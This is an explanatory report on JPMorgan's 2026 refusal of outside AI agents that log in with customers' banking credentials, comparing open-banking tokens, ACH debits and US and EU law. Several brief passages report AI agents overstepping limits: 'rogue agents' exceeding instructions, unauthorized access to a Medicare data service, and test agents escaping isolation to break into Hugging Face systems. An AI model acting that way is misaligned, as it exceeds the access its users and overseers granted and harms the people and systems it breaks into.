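# JPMorgan's block on outside AI agents in customer accounts

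## What Jamie Dimon said and what JPMorgan blocks

On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told stock analysts that the bank would not allow "just any outside agent" into the company. He was talking about AI agents, software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in several steps, such as logging in to a website, finding a bill and paying it. Hong reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) that a bank spokesperson then confirmed that JPMorgan turns such agents away when it detects them using customers' banking credentials. The bank's own position was narrower than the bar on outside agents moving money or paying bills that some press reports described, and it left open several points that matter to a customer.

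An outside agent, or third-party agent, is an AI agent from a company other than the customer's bank. The bank's own software doesn't count, even if it does the same job. The agents that drew attention in October 2026 were mostly personal agents, which consumers use for everyday tasks. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out, opening sites and filling in forms as needed. Household finance is an obvious use because checking balances, paying bills on time and moving spare cash into savings are dull, repetitive jobs. Each requires some kind of access to a bank account.

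The best-known personal agent that autumn was Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026. Meta pitched it for sending emails, booking travel and managing calendars, but Hong reports that its financial abilities were a focal point of the launch. These abilities depend on Plaid, a data aggregator that connects bank accounts to other companies' apps. Muse users can link their accounts through Plaid and share balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage details to get personal guidance. The part of Plaid's announcement that Hong quotes describes a conversation about the user's money and doesn't mention Muse paying anyone.

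Amazon had already blocked Muse from its marketplace in September, saying that the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). If Amazon was right, Muse got bank data through an official connection but used customers' own logins at Amazon. JPMorgan's policy depends on the difference between these two types of access. Consumers have doubts too, and PYMNTS reports that only 35% would let an agent access their saved payment credentials.

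JPMorgan's rules matter more than most banks' because of its size. It is the largest US bank by assets (Faridi, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*, 2026), with $5.1 trillion at the end of September, according to Hong. In February its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said in JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026) that the bank had more than 86 million US customers and that the whole firm handled about $12 trillion of payments a day. A personal agent that cannot work with a JPMorgan account is of limited use to tens of millions of people.

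### The exchange on the earnings call

Dimon made the remark on the bank's third-quarter earnings call. A Chinese translation of the call, 金融界's *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026), gives the exchange in order. Ebrahim Poonawala, an analyst at Bank of America Securities, opened by asking how the executives saw the risk that AI agents would disrupt banking. He also asked whether the recent run of "rogue agents" made it harder for a bank to use agents internally, and so to keep up with competitors.

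Neither part of the question was about whether JPMorgan would let in other companies' agents. Barnum answered first and described personal agents as part of the competition for customers' money that the bank had long faced. Barnum also mentioned Smart Cash, a JPMorgan product that had launched as a targeted pilot in the preceding weeks. Banking Dive describes it as an AI-powered tool that automatically moves a customer's money out of a checking account to where it earns more, and back. So the bank was testing software that moves customers' money without a new instruction each time, in the same month it became known for refusing outside software that might do something similar. The two positions are consistent, since a bank can inspect and switch off its own product. The pilot shows that JPMorgan's objection is to who supplies the agent and how it gets in, not to automation itself.

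Dimon then added the remark that made the news. In 金融界's translation, he said that JPMorgan uses agents internally, will continue to do so, and will also use them to serve customers. He called agents tools and said the bank was neither for nor against them. He then said the bank had to make sure that agents did not harm its customers, a greater worry because there might be thousands of agents out of control.

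Hong quotes Dimon in English as saying, "You don't want rogue agents." Dimon took the term from Poonawala's question. It refers loosely to agents that act beyond what their users or makers intended. People were talking about rogue agents because of incidents, mentioned by Hong, in which AI agents gained unauthorized access to a government service that publishes Medicare statistics. Those incidents differ considerably from a personal agent paying the wrong bill, and Dimon cited no case from JPMorgan's own accounts in his answer.

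Dimon then said that people who use these tools should understand the risks, including a transfer of liability to customers who let an agent in. He did not explain the legal basis for that transfer. He said the bank had to "protect our customer in the right kind of way" and added, "So we're building tools to do that too." He ended by refusing to give outside agents open entry, which he called "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan".

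Dimon's remark is weak evidence of JPMorgan's policy because it was an aside at the end of an answer to a different question. He did not define an outside agent, and "come in inside the company" could equally describe an agent in a customer's account or one on the bank's internal network. Barnum and the spokesperson provided the details.

Barnum said on the call that JPMorgan blocks some credential-sharing services that enable agents to move money, and he called the approach insecure, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Credential sharing means giving another person, company or program the username and password to one's account. The article also reports that the bank was working on a safer way to support agent access. 金融界's summary of the call lists a second target, screen scraping, which means logging in with a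 customer's credentials and reading data off the pages meant for the customer. The term does not appear in the outlet's translation of the exchange with Poonawala, so the evidence that JPMorgan announced a block on scraping that day is weaker than the evidence on credential sharing.

A program that scrapes pages needs only permission to see an account, called read access, while one that pays bills needs write access, which lets it change the account or move money. A customer's password ordinarily gives both, so a service that asked for it only to show a balance could, in principle, also send a payment.

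### What the bank blocks and what it permits

The spokesperson told Hong that JPMorgan does not allow access when it detects a third-party agent "attempting to access accounts by obtaining customers' banking credentials". The spokesperson also said, "We support secure, customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers." Open banking means sharing account data or starting payments, with the customer's consent, through a bank's official connection. Plaid is one such provider.

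| What an outside agent does | JPMorgan's position in October 2026 | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in with a customer's username and password | The bank refuses access when it detects the agent | Spokesperson, to Hong |
| Moves money by way of a credential-sharing service | The bank blocks "some" of these services | Barnum, in EconoTimes |
| Receives account data through an open-banking provider, with the customer's consent | The bank supports this kind of data sharing | Spokesperson, to Hong |
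| Starts a payment through an official connection | Left unsaid | – |
| Pays a shop with the customer's JPMorgan card | Left unsaid; the bank took steps on card payments later | – |
| Asks the bank for approval as a trusted agent | Left unsaid, beyond the promise of a safer way in | – |

The spokesperson said the bank stops an agent "when" it detects one, so the block works only when JPMorgan can tell software from a customer at a keyboard. The spokesperson also mentioned data sharing but not payments. Open banking can in principle include payments, but JPMorgan made no commitment about them in this statement.

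Barnum's "some" is harder to reconcile with the spokesperson's flat refusal. JPMorgan may object to every credential-sharing service but have identified only some of them so far. Or it may tolerate certain older services, such as budgeting apps that customers have used for years, while acting against those that can move money. The bank's public remarks fit either explanation, but the difference matters to customers whose apps still use a stored password.

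A customer who links a JPMorgan account to Muse through Plaid and asks how much they spent on groceries last month is using the kind of connection that the bank says it supports. If the same customer gave Muse the account password and told it to pay the electricity bill, the bank would refuse the login if it detected it. Even the first case is not entirely certain, because the spokesperson did not say whether JPMorgan treats data that goes to an AI agent differently from data that goes to an ordinary budgeting app.

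The headlines left out most of this detail. Fortune published Hong's article under a headline saying that Dimon "bars outside AI agents like Meta's Muse" from JPMorgan accounts, although the article included the spokesperson's support for open banking. PYMNTS described the news as a refusal to let outside agents "move money or pay bills", but used the narrower phrase "unvetted outside AI agents" in its list of highlights. Faridi's headline also described the bank as restricting external agents in general, although the article reported Dimon's qualifier. EconoTimes came closest a week later with the phrase "some credential-sharing services".

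A bank that refuses "just any" agent can still admit particular ones. The word "unvetted" also suggests that an agent could be admitted after some kind of review. Dimon's published words do not describe such a review, and in October JPMorgan had named no criteria, application process or date.

The broad headlines were therefore close to accurate about the practical effect on payments. An agent needs access to a JPMorgan account to pay bills from inside it, but the bank blocks agents from logging in with a customer's password where it can, and the only alternative it endorsed was for sharing data. The headlines were wrong about reading accounts, because a customer could still let an agent see balances and transactions through an open-banking provider. They also made the refusal sound permanent, although the bank had said it was working on a safer form of access.

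### Other institutions in the same month

JPMorgan was one of several large firms to set limits on outside agents that month. Charles Schwab, one of the largest US brokers, with $13.3 trillion of client assets, followed a day later. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on an earnings call on 14 October that Schwab was intercepting unauthorized agents that tried to log in on clients' behalf, according to 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Wurster explained his reasoning more explicitly than Dimon did. He said he was concerned about outside agents using clients' credentials to operate in Schwab's systems beyond its control, not about AI itself. Schwab planned to offer a controlled connection instead, which could not be used to transfer money.

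The same report covers two more of the four biggest US banks. Citi does not permit third-party agents to log in to customers' accounts or transact directly on its digital banking platform, a more categorical rule than anything Dimon said. Bank of America had also restricted agents' access, but its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, emphasized that a human should take part in the authorization before money leaves an account. On that reasoning, an agent might prepare a payment for the customer to confirm. Schwab's test is instead how the software gained access, so on Wurster's reasoning an agent that logged in with a customer's password would be unwelcome even if it only viewed the account.

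Mills's *Scoop* (2026), published by Axios on 22 October, reported that unvetted AI agents were already getting into US bank accounts, and named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks rushing to contain the risk. Within two days, other outlets were describing a broader move by banks to block agents. Abdullahi's *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (2026) gave security as the banks' reason. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) listed Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi among the banks restricting outside tools.

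The public evidence behind the alarm was limited. According to EconoTimes, the Axios report relied on people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. Axios did not say that every bank it named had confirmed an incident. In the cases it described, customers had let agents use their logins, although many banks require customers to sign in themselves, and some agents appeared to have exceeded their instructions. Morgan Stanley had already begun to restrict outside agents, but its spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed any rogue AI agents on its platforms. Its restriction therefore looks like a precaution against this kind of access.

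## How outside software gets into a bank account

Suppose a JPMorgan customer asks a personal agent to pay a $140 electricity bill from a checking account. The agent might log in to the bank's website with the customer's password, or use an open-banking connection, which doesn't need the password. It might also stay out of the bank's systems and arrange for the electricity company to collect the money from the account. JPMorgan's October statements ruled out only the password login. But open-banking connections in the United States usually can't send payments, so the agent's best chance of paying this bill is through the electricity company.

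### Logging in as the customer

An agent that works through the bank's website needs the customer's username and password, and usually a one-time code that the bank sends by text or email. The customer hands over the login and passes on the code when it arrives. The agent opens the site in a browser, interprets each page, and clicks and types as a person would. To pay a $140 electricity bill, it would go to the bill-payment page, add the electricity company as a payee, enter the amount and confirm.

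Muse has the tools to do this. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent runs in the cloud on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and has its own browser. Users can type passwords into that browser. Meta also planned to support 1Password, a password manager, so that Muse could use people's existing logins.

Meta says the passwords go into secure storage, and that Muse can use them but not see them. Presumably the system fills in the login form without showing the password to the AI model, which makes it harder for the model to leak it. The bank still receives the same username and password, and hiding the password from the model doesn't limit what Muse can do once it is logged in. Muse also asks the user before sensitive actions such as purchases, and a separate Meta agent called Sentinel has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. The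 bank cannot inspect or enforce these controls.

Screen scraping is an older, simpler method. A scraping service stores the customer's login and runs a script that copies balances and transactions, perhaps every night. Scraping and credential sharing were common in 2018, according to *Financial industry unites enhance data security innovation and consumer control*, an announcement from FS-ISAC, a cybersecurity group for financial firms. A scraping script typically depends on the layout of particular pages and breaks when the bank redesigns them. An AI agent interprets each page as it goes, so it can attempt tasks that nobody wrote a script for, such as paying a new biller.

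In both cases the bank receives a correct username and password, perhaps from a computer it doesn't recognize. The agent has no identity of its own in the bank's records, so the bank has to infer from other signs that software is using the account. Once logged in, the agent can do almost anything the customer can do online, from reading years of statements to adding payees.

The customer can withdraw this access by disconnecting the bank in Muse, but then has to rely on Meta to stop using the login. Changing the password at the bank doesn't depend on Meta, but it also cuts off every other service that uses the old password. Neither method lets the customer leave the agent with view-only access.

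Suppose a customer asks an outside AI agent to pay a $140 electricity bill. JPMorgan's block stops the agent at the login, before it reaches the bill-payment page. If the bank doesn't detect the agent, the $140 leaves the account as if the customer had sent it.

Some Muse users seem to have tried this at financial firms. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. That is a small number for a broker of Schwab's size, but it includes only the attempts Schwab caught.

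### A token in place of a password

Open banking lets customers grant access to their accounts without sharing their bank password. Most large US banks do this with OAuth, a standard method for giving another company limited access to a user's account. Plaid lists Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, among the major institutions that use it, along with Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citi.

An aggregator such as Plaid saves an app's developer from building a separate connection to each of the thousands of banks that customers might use. Plaid's *Implementing the OAuth flow*, a guide for banks, sets out the process in five steps. For a customer who wants to link a Chase account to Muse, it would go roughly as follows:

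1. The customer picks Chase in Plaid's window, and Plaid sends the customer's browser to the bank's own login page. Plaid's request lists the kinds of access it wants, called scopes. In the guide's example these cover account, customer and transaction information.
2. The customer logs in at the bank and gives a second proof of identity, such as a code from a text message. Plaid requires the message to name the app that is asking, so that the customer knows what the code is for.
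3. The bank sends the browser back to Plaid with a temporary code.
4. Plaid's server sends that code straight to the bank's server, along with a secret that the bank issued to Plaid earlier. If both are right, the bank replies with tokens, which are strings of characters that Plaid can present in place of a password.
5. Plaid checks that the reply is genuine, uses a token to request the data and passes the data on to Muse.

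The temporary code is a precaution against theft. Malicious software might copy the code as it passes through the customer's browser, but a thief couldn't exchange it for a token without Plaid's secret. Plaid also advises banks to make each code work only once and expire after ten minutes.

The tokens also expire. An access token, which Plaid sends when it requests data, typically lasts 15 minutes, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. A refresh token lets Plaid get new access tokens without involving the customer, so the app can keep a balance up to date for a year. Plaid recommends that refresh tokens last at least 13 months, because customers have to renew their consent every 12. Chase's settings may differ from this advice. Plaid's *OAuth guide* for app developers doesn't list Chase among the US institutions that require customers to renew consent periodically.

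With OAuth, the bank knows that a request comes from Plaid, which customer approved it, and which app it is for. It can refuse one app without locking out the customer. It can also offer narrower access than a password would. A customer might share a checking account but not a credit card under the same login, or personal details but not past transactions.

Plaid already requires developers on paid plans to complete a questionnaire about their security practices before their apps can connect to Chase. The questionnaire covers how the developer manages risk, which is different from testing how an AI agent behaves when asked to handle money.

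JPMorgan Chase says in *Open banking should be built on trust* that 25 million customers share data with more than 20,000 apps, and that it has agreements with every aggregator using its secure channels. Those customers make up more than a quarter of its US customers, so the service was already widely used when the spokesperson endorsed it in October.

Customers withdraw access at the bank, without changing their password. Chase customers do this in the Security Center of the bank's online portal, which Plaid warns developers is the only place customers can revoke or limit its access to a Chase account. If an app deletes its Chase connection and the customer later links the account again with the same login, the earlier permissions still apply.

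McGuirk (2026), in *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, writes that people can manage their connections through Plaid Portal, Plaid's own control page. Customers can probably use the portal to cut Muse off from Plaid, but Plaid probably keeps its permission from Chase until the customer removes it at Chase. Deleting the app may do even less. JPMorgan cites a survey in which 78% of people who used financial apps didn't know that aggregators regularly access personal data even after a user closes or deletes an app. The survey came from The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, which have an interest in the finding. But removing an app and revoking access are also separate steps according to Plaid's own instructions.

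Some aggregator connections require customers to share their bank passwords. Chase's *Plaid signs data agreement with JPMC* announced a switch to tokens so that Plaid would no longer store customers' usernames and passwords. Apps were due to start moving in the first half of 2019. At institutions without OAuth, customers typically enter their login in Plaid's own window. According to Plaid, no Canadian institution uses OAuth connections yet. JPMorgan's distinction between credential sharing and open banking therefore depends on how a company connects to a bank, and the same aggregator may use both methods at different banks.

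### Why the Muse connection can read but probably can't pay

Muse's official link to bank accounts mostly gives it information. McGuirk, who leads Plaid's AI partnerships, names four Plaid products behind the connection: Transactions, Investments, Liabilities and Balance. Muse could use these to tell the customer that the checking account holds enough to cover the $140, that the last three electricity bills were lower, and that a mortgage payment is due on Friday, but not to pay the bill.

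Plaid has products that help move money, including Transfer and Auth, which supplies account and routing numbers. McGuirk mentions neither, but the list may not be complete. McGuirk also writes that customers can "take action" through Muse, but doesn't describe a payment. The evidence therefore suggests read access, although Plaid hasn't explicitly ruled out anything more.

Such a connection is normal in the United States, partly because of the technical standard behind it. The standard is published by the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a nonprofit whose members include banks, aggregators and payment networks. It defines a common set of requests that one company's software can send to another's to obtain financial data. The FDX *FAQ* explains that the standard uses OAuth and lets users prove their identity without sharing their logins with third parties.

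The standard has mainly served to share information. In the core part of version 5.0, Financial Data Exchange describes the account and transaction functions as searching and viewing, and even the "Money Movement" category is for viewing details. This is only suggestive, because other parts of the standard may allow more and version 5.0 is old. API Evangelist, which catalogs such interfaces, lists 6.5 as the current release.

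Financial Data Exchange's *Getting Started with Open Banking* (2023) notes that government rules in many countries cover both the sharing of data and the starting of payments by the account holder, while North American rules were still evolving. The US rules remain unsettled, and they deal with a right to data rather than to starting payments.

Open banking has become an everyday service in some of those countries. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF Response to CFPB* (2025) reports 55 million active users in Brazil, a quarter of the population, and 15 million in the United Kingdom. The foundation publishes the security standard that these systems use, so it has reason to promote them, and its figures don't separate people who make payments from people who only share data. OAuth works equally well with a scope that allows payments, so most US connections lack them because of rules and business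 choices.

American apps also had less need for a payment connection, because they could already collect money with an account number. That may have reduced the pressure on banks to build one.

Banks have started to apply the same division to AI agents. EconoTimes, summarizing the Axios report, says some banks allow or are considering view-only connections for agents. PYMNTS reports the same division at JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Schwab.

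The industry was working on access for AI agents before October. In April, Financial Data Exchange (2026) launched an initiative on agents that transmit account data. Financial Data Exchange's *Recap of FDX Webinar* (2026) lists Matt Setless, JPMorgan's head of product for open banking, among the speakers at a July session on agents. So JPMorgan was discussing official access for agents with other companies while trying to keep agents from using passwords. The April announcement is about moving data, but it doesn't promise a way to send payments.

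### Collecting the money from outside

The electricity company can collect its $140 without anyone logging in to JPMorgan. It uses the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US network through which banks exchange batches of electronic payments such as wages and household bills. A company can use ACH to send money to an account or, with the customer's authorization, to withdraw money through an ACH debit.

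The customer gives the electricity company an account number and a routing number, which identifies the bank, and agrees to the payment. The company's bank submits a $140 debit to the network. The network passes it to JPMorgan, which takes the money from the customer's account. Many Americans already pay their utilities this way every month, without an AI agent.

An agent could set up the same payment on the electricity company's website. It might type in the two numbers, or press the payment button if the customer had already saved them there. JPMorgan would receive a debit with the company's name, the amount and the account number. An ordinary debit doesn't show whether a person or a program filled in the form.

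An agent can do much less with the two numbers than with a password. They don't reveal the balance or past transactions, and the agent can't submit a debit itself, because only a company with access to the network through a bank can do that. But the numbers work with any biller that accepts them, so an agent could use them to set up payments the customer didn't ask for, and JPMorgan might learn of the problem only when the customer complained.

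JPMorgan very probably still allows these debits. Its October statements concerned credentials and didn't mention ACH, and its official data channel supplies the numbers a debit needs. According to Plaid's guide for developers, Chase gives substitute account and routing numbers to apps that use Auth or Transfer, and companies can use them for ACH payments. NerdWallet's *Trouble linking your bank account* explains that the bank translates the substitute number back to the real one, so deposits and withdrawals work as usual. JPMorgan also lists payments and account verification among the uses of its open-banking channel.

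This evidence is incomplete because Plaid's guide predates the October announcements and JPMorgan hasn't said how it would treat a debit it knew an agent had arranged. But a ban on such debits would be hard to enforce, since they look like any other utility payment. The bank could refuse to supply account numbers to apps it knows are agents, but the customer could still read the numbers off a check and type them in.

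Account numbers also complicate the distinction between read access and write access. Chase shares them as data, so an app needs only read access to get them, but a company can then use them, with the customer's authorization, to take money out of the account. A bank that calls a connection view-only therefore has to decide whether the app may view account numbers. McGuirk's list for Muse doesn't include the product that supplies them.

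To stop a debit, the customer can cancel the authorization with the electricity company or order JPMorgan not to pay. For recurring debits, US rules let the customer stop a payment by notifying the bank at least three business days before it is due. Ending an app's access to data may not stop the debits. Plaid reports that at PNC, another large US bank, the substitute numbers keep working after the data connection expires. A cautious Chase customer would remove the app in the Security Center and cancel the debit separately.

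The agent may still need to get into the electricity company's website. If it uses the customer's login there, the customer is again sharing credentials, this time for the electricity account. The electricity company could object, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse, but JPMorgan's block doesn't affect that login. If the company takes cards, Muse may not need the bank account number either, because Stripe lets it pay through a wallet called Link once the customer approves the amount.

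## Whether a bank may refuse access, in the United States and Europe

In late 2026, no federal rule in force required JPMorgan to let an outside agent into a customer's account. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers access to account data, but a court has blocked the rule that would put it into practice. Even in full force, that rule would require a bank to share information, not to accept payment orders. European Union law requires a bank to accept a payment order that a licensed outside company sends for a customer, as long as the customer approves it. A Chase customer who wants an agent to pay an electricity bill from inside the account therefore needs the bank's permission, while a customer in Dublin has a legal right to use a company that does nearly the same thing.

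### What section 1033 covers

Section 1033, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Consumer rights to access information*, requires a bank to give consumers, on request, the information it holds about their accounts, including transactions, costs, charges and usage data, in an electronic form they can use. The bank may withhold confidential commercial information, such as the algorithm behind a credit score, and data it collected to prevent fraud or money laundering. It may also withhold information that another law makes confidential or that it cannot retrieve in the ordinary course of business.

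The section does not mention payments. A customer could use it to demand a record of past electricity payments, but not to make the bank accept the next one. The right is also "subject to rules prescribed by the Bureau", meaning the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance. A bank can therefore argue that the right has little practical force until the CFPB has a rule in effect.

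Whether an AI agent could make the request depends on who counts as a consumer. The U.S. Code extends the word to "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". "Agent" here almost certainly has its legal meaning of a person or company with authority to act for someone else, and doesn't include software. Congress had already defined a separate term for software in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, a law on electronic signatures and records. Under that law, an "electronic agent" is a computer program or other automated means that can start an action without a person reviewing it at the time (BankersOnline's *Definitions* reproduces the wording). Section 1033 doesn't use that term.

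Muse itself is therefore probably not a customer's representative under section 1033, but Meta, as a company, might be. A customer who runs an agent on a home computer can argue instead that the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, because no other company is making the request. Even if a court agreed, the customer would gain only a right to data.

### The 2024 rule and the banks' lawsuit

The CFPB issued its rule in October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule required banks with at least $850 million in assets, and certain other companies, to share account data with consumers and with "authorized third parties", companies that had the consumer's consent. The data covered 24 months of transactions, the terms of the account and personal account information.

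The rule did not exclude a company because its product used an AI model. Meta could have qualified by telling customers what data it wanted, getting their consent and accepting limits on how it used the data. Those limits would have mattered to Meta in particular, since the rule did not let a company collect bank data for one service and then use it for targeted advertising. Consent expired after a year unless the customer renewed it, according to Banking Dive.

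The rule's closest provision to payments required banks to share the account and routing numbers that a company needs to collect money through ACH, though banks could supply substitute numbers. The rule did not require banks to accept an instruction from that company to send money.

Under the rule, banks could also refuse a third party over a specific security risk if they applied the same standard to everyone. They had to stop third parties from using a customer's own login to enter the official data connection. The rule would therefore probably have allowed JPMorgan to block agents that log in with passwords, because the bank offers an official connection for data.

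JPMorgan still objected to the rule, and its spokesperson told Banking Dive in 2024 that it meant "open season for more fraud and scams". Forcht Bank, the Kentucky Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, sued as soon as the Bureau finalized the rule, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Section 1033 Open Banking Rule Stayed as CFPB Initiates New Rulemaking* (2025). After the Trump administration took office, the Bureau asked the court to set aside its own rule as "unlawful". That left the rule's defense to a trade group for fintech companies, which sell financial services through software and often depend on bank data.

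### JPMorgan's charges for data

The 2024 rule generally prohibited banks from charging for the data it covered. In July 2025, when the rule appeared to be about to end, JPMorgan told data aggregators that it would start charging for access that had generally been free.

Banks argued that section 1033 does not forbid them from recovering reasonable costs and that secure connections are expensive to maintain, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). JPMorgan added that only 13% of the data requests reaching its systems came from customers making transactions, PYMNTS reported. The bank complained that aggregators were loading its systems with requests no customer had made at that moment, and each extra transfer gave thieves another copy of the data to target.

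The 13% figure is good evidence about load but weak evidence about usefulness. A budgeting app that refreshes a balance every night sends about 30 requests a month, while the customer may make one transfer through it or none. JPMorgan's measure leaves out nearly all of those requests, although the customer signed up for an up-to-date balance. AI agents would probably lower the share further, because an agent that watches for a bill or for spare cash has to check the account far more often than a person would.

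Banks' compliance costs look modest. The CFPB acknowledged that banks would spend up to $47 million a year to comply with its rule, according to American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule*. If JPMorgan alone spent that much, it would come to less than $2 a year for each of its 25 million customers who share data. A charge much higher than that would need a justification other than recovering costs.

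Fintech companies and their trade groups argued that the information belongs to the customer, who has already paid for the account, and that a large bank could use charges to make rival services unaffordable. Crypto companies joined them because their own customers use the same connections to move ordinary money in and out. JD Supra's *Glimmers Of Clarity Appear Amid Open Banking Disarray* describes a short lobbying campaign that seems to have worked. On 29 July 2025 the Bureau dropped its request to strike down the rule and asked the court to pause the case while it wrote a new rule. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* attributes the reversal at least partly to the campaign.

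JPMorgan still reached an agreement with Plaid in September 2025 under which Plaid pays for access, at a price the companies did not publish. PYMNTS sees the block on agents as a repeat of this dispute. The two cases are similar in that the bank replaced access on outsiders' terms with access on its own. But in 2025 JPMorgan accepted Plaid's method of connecting and wanted money for it, whereas in October 2026 it objected to how the agents connected.

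Because the federal rule is blocked, Muse's access to Chase data depends on this private contract. The two companies could agree on special terms for AI agents, such as a higher price or a limit on how often an agent may check an account, and customers might never see those terms.

### Where the rule stood in late 2026

The Bureau began again on 22 August 2025 with a notice that contained 36 questions and no draft rule. It asked who may act for a consumer, whether banks may charge, and what to do about security and privacy. In the notice, the Bureau described the text of section 1033 as "quite sparse", according to the trade publication Payments Dive. The Bureau received 13,979 comment letters, thousands of them form letters, according to American Banker.

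On 29 October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky suspended the rule's compliance dates (CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* page) and barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it. The Bureau, which expected to run out of money by the end of that year, then planned an interim rule (Cooley's *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon*), which it could put into effect before taking public comments. Credit unions objected that this would cause confusion, and in January 2026 the Bureau returned to the ordinary process of taking comments first (CU Times' *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite* (2026)). The deadline for the largest banks, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

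The Bureau sent a new proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations on 6 August 2026. It was still under review in October, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide by Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing services to banks. The review normally takes up to 90 days, so it was expected to end in early November, but it can run longer. After the proposal was published, the public would have about 60 days to comment, and the Bureau would still have to write the final rule. A binding new rule before 2027 was therefore very unlikely.

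The Bureau had not published the text by October, but it will probably allow some charges. An August PYMNTS headline read *CFPB Says Data Aggregators Should Pay Fees*. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reported that experts expected either banks or fintech companies to sue, depending on how the fees worked.

For AI agents, the definition of a representative could matter more than the fees. Fees make access more expensive, but a narrow definition could end the right of access altogether for a company such as Meta. The Bureau might, for instance, confine the word to people and firms, such as trustees, that owe the consumer a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the consumer's interests first. The makers of AI agents ordinarily owe no such duty.

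New York may act sooner. Two matching bills from March 2026 would ban fees for sharing data with authorized third parties, cover small businesses as well as consumers, and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Like section 1033, the bills concern data. Bloom Credit notes that they would apply to out-of-state institutions with customers in New York. Both were still in committee in October. JPMorgan's main bank has a federal charter, so it could argue that federal law overrides parts of such a law.

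### Europe's right to start a payment

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), from 2015, created the right that American law lacks. Anyone with a payment account available online may use a payment initiation service, a company that sends the bank a payment order for the customer. The bank must treat that order like one from the customer unless it has objective reasons not to. The bank cannot require a contract with the company first, so it has no opportunity to negotiate a price as JPMorgan did with Plaid.

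A customer with a €140 electricity bill might use the service like this:

1. The customer asks the company to pay the bill, and the company prepares an order for €140 to the electricity supplier.
2. The company contacts the bank and proves its identity with a digital certificate.
3. The bank asks the customer to approve the payment, usually in the bank's own app, which shows the amount and the payee.
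4. The customer approves it with two kinds of proof out of three: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something the customer has, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint.
5. The bank sends the money.

PSD2 calls the approval in the fourth step strong customer authentication. For online payments, it produces a code that works only for the amount and payee the customer approved. The code would fail if an agent, or someone who had tampered with the agent, changed the payee afterward.

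PSD2 still lets a bank deny access to a particular company for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" related to unauthorized or fraudulent access. The bank must normally tell the customer, and it must report the refusal to the national regulator, which can examine the evidence. Dimon's statement that open entry is too risky would not meet this test on its own, because it is a judgment about agents in general rather than evidence about one company.

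The maker of an AI agent could get a licence in principle. National regulators license companies, not software, and PSD2 doesn't exclude a company because an AI model prepares its payment orders. An applicant needs €50,000 of initial capital, insurance or a similar guarantee, competent managers and a security policy that satisfies the regulator. A company of Meta's size could easily afford this, but it would have more difficulty showing that it can control a system whose behavior it cannot fully predict. A maker might also work through a company that already has a licence, as Muse works through Plaid in the United States.

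A licence would not let an agent pay bills unattended, though, because the customer normally has to approve each payment. Banks may waive this requirement for some payments, such as those to a payee on the customer's trusted list or repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, but they don't have to. The right also covers only payment accounts, so it would not help an agent trade shares in a brokerage account. PSD2 does not protect an agent that logs in with the customer's password and doesn't identify itself.

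In June 2023, the European Commission proposed replacing PSD2 with a new directive, mainly on licensing, and a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. On 27 November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on both. The new rules keep the right to start payments through a licensed company, forbid a list of obstacles that banks have created, and give customers a dashboard where they can see and withdraw permissions. They apply only after a transition of more than a year, so PSD2 still applied to banks in late 2026.

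The United Kingdom kept equivalent rules when it left the EU. They apply to JPMorgan because it has offered current accounts in Britain under the Chase name since 2021. The bank therefore already has to accept payment orders from licensed third parties for its British customers, but it offers American customers no such right.

### Who should choose the agent

The best argument for letting a bank refuse access is that it cannot judge how an outside agent will behave. Meta can change the model behind Muse overnight, and a bank could use a licence or contract to assess Meta as a company, but not to predict how Muse will respond to a misleading web page. If a bank had to admit every agent, its security would depend on the least careful developer.

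An incident in July 2026 gives this argument some support. OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They were experimental systems, not a consumer product, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a personal agent would misbehave. But it shows that a leading developer can lose control of its own agents, which gives a bank less reason to rely on a developer's assurances.

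Banks also object to carrying the risk of choices they didn't make. *1033 Error* (2025), a report against the 2024 rule from the Southwest Public Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that the rule created lopsided liability and security risks. The Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for retail banks, has warned that customers who give an agent their payment credentials may lose their usual protection and face unexpected losses.

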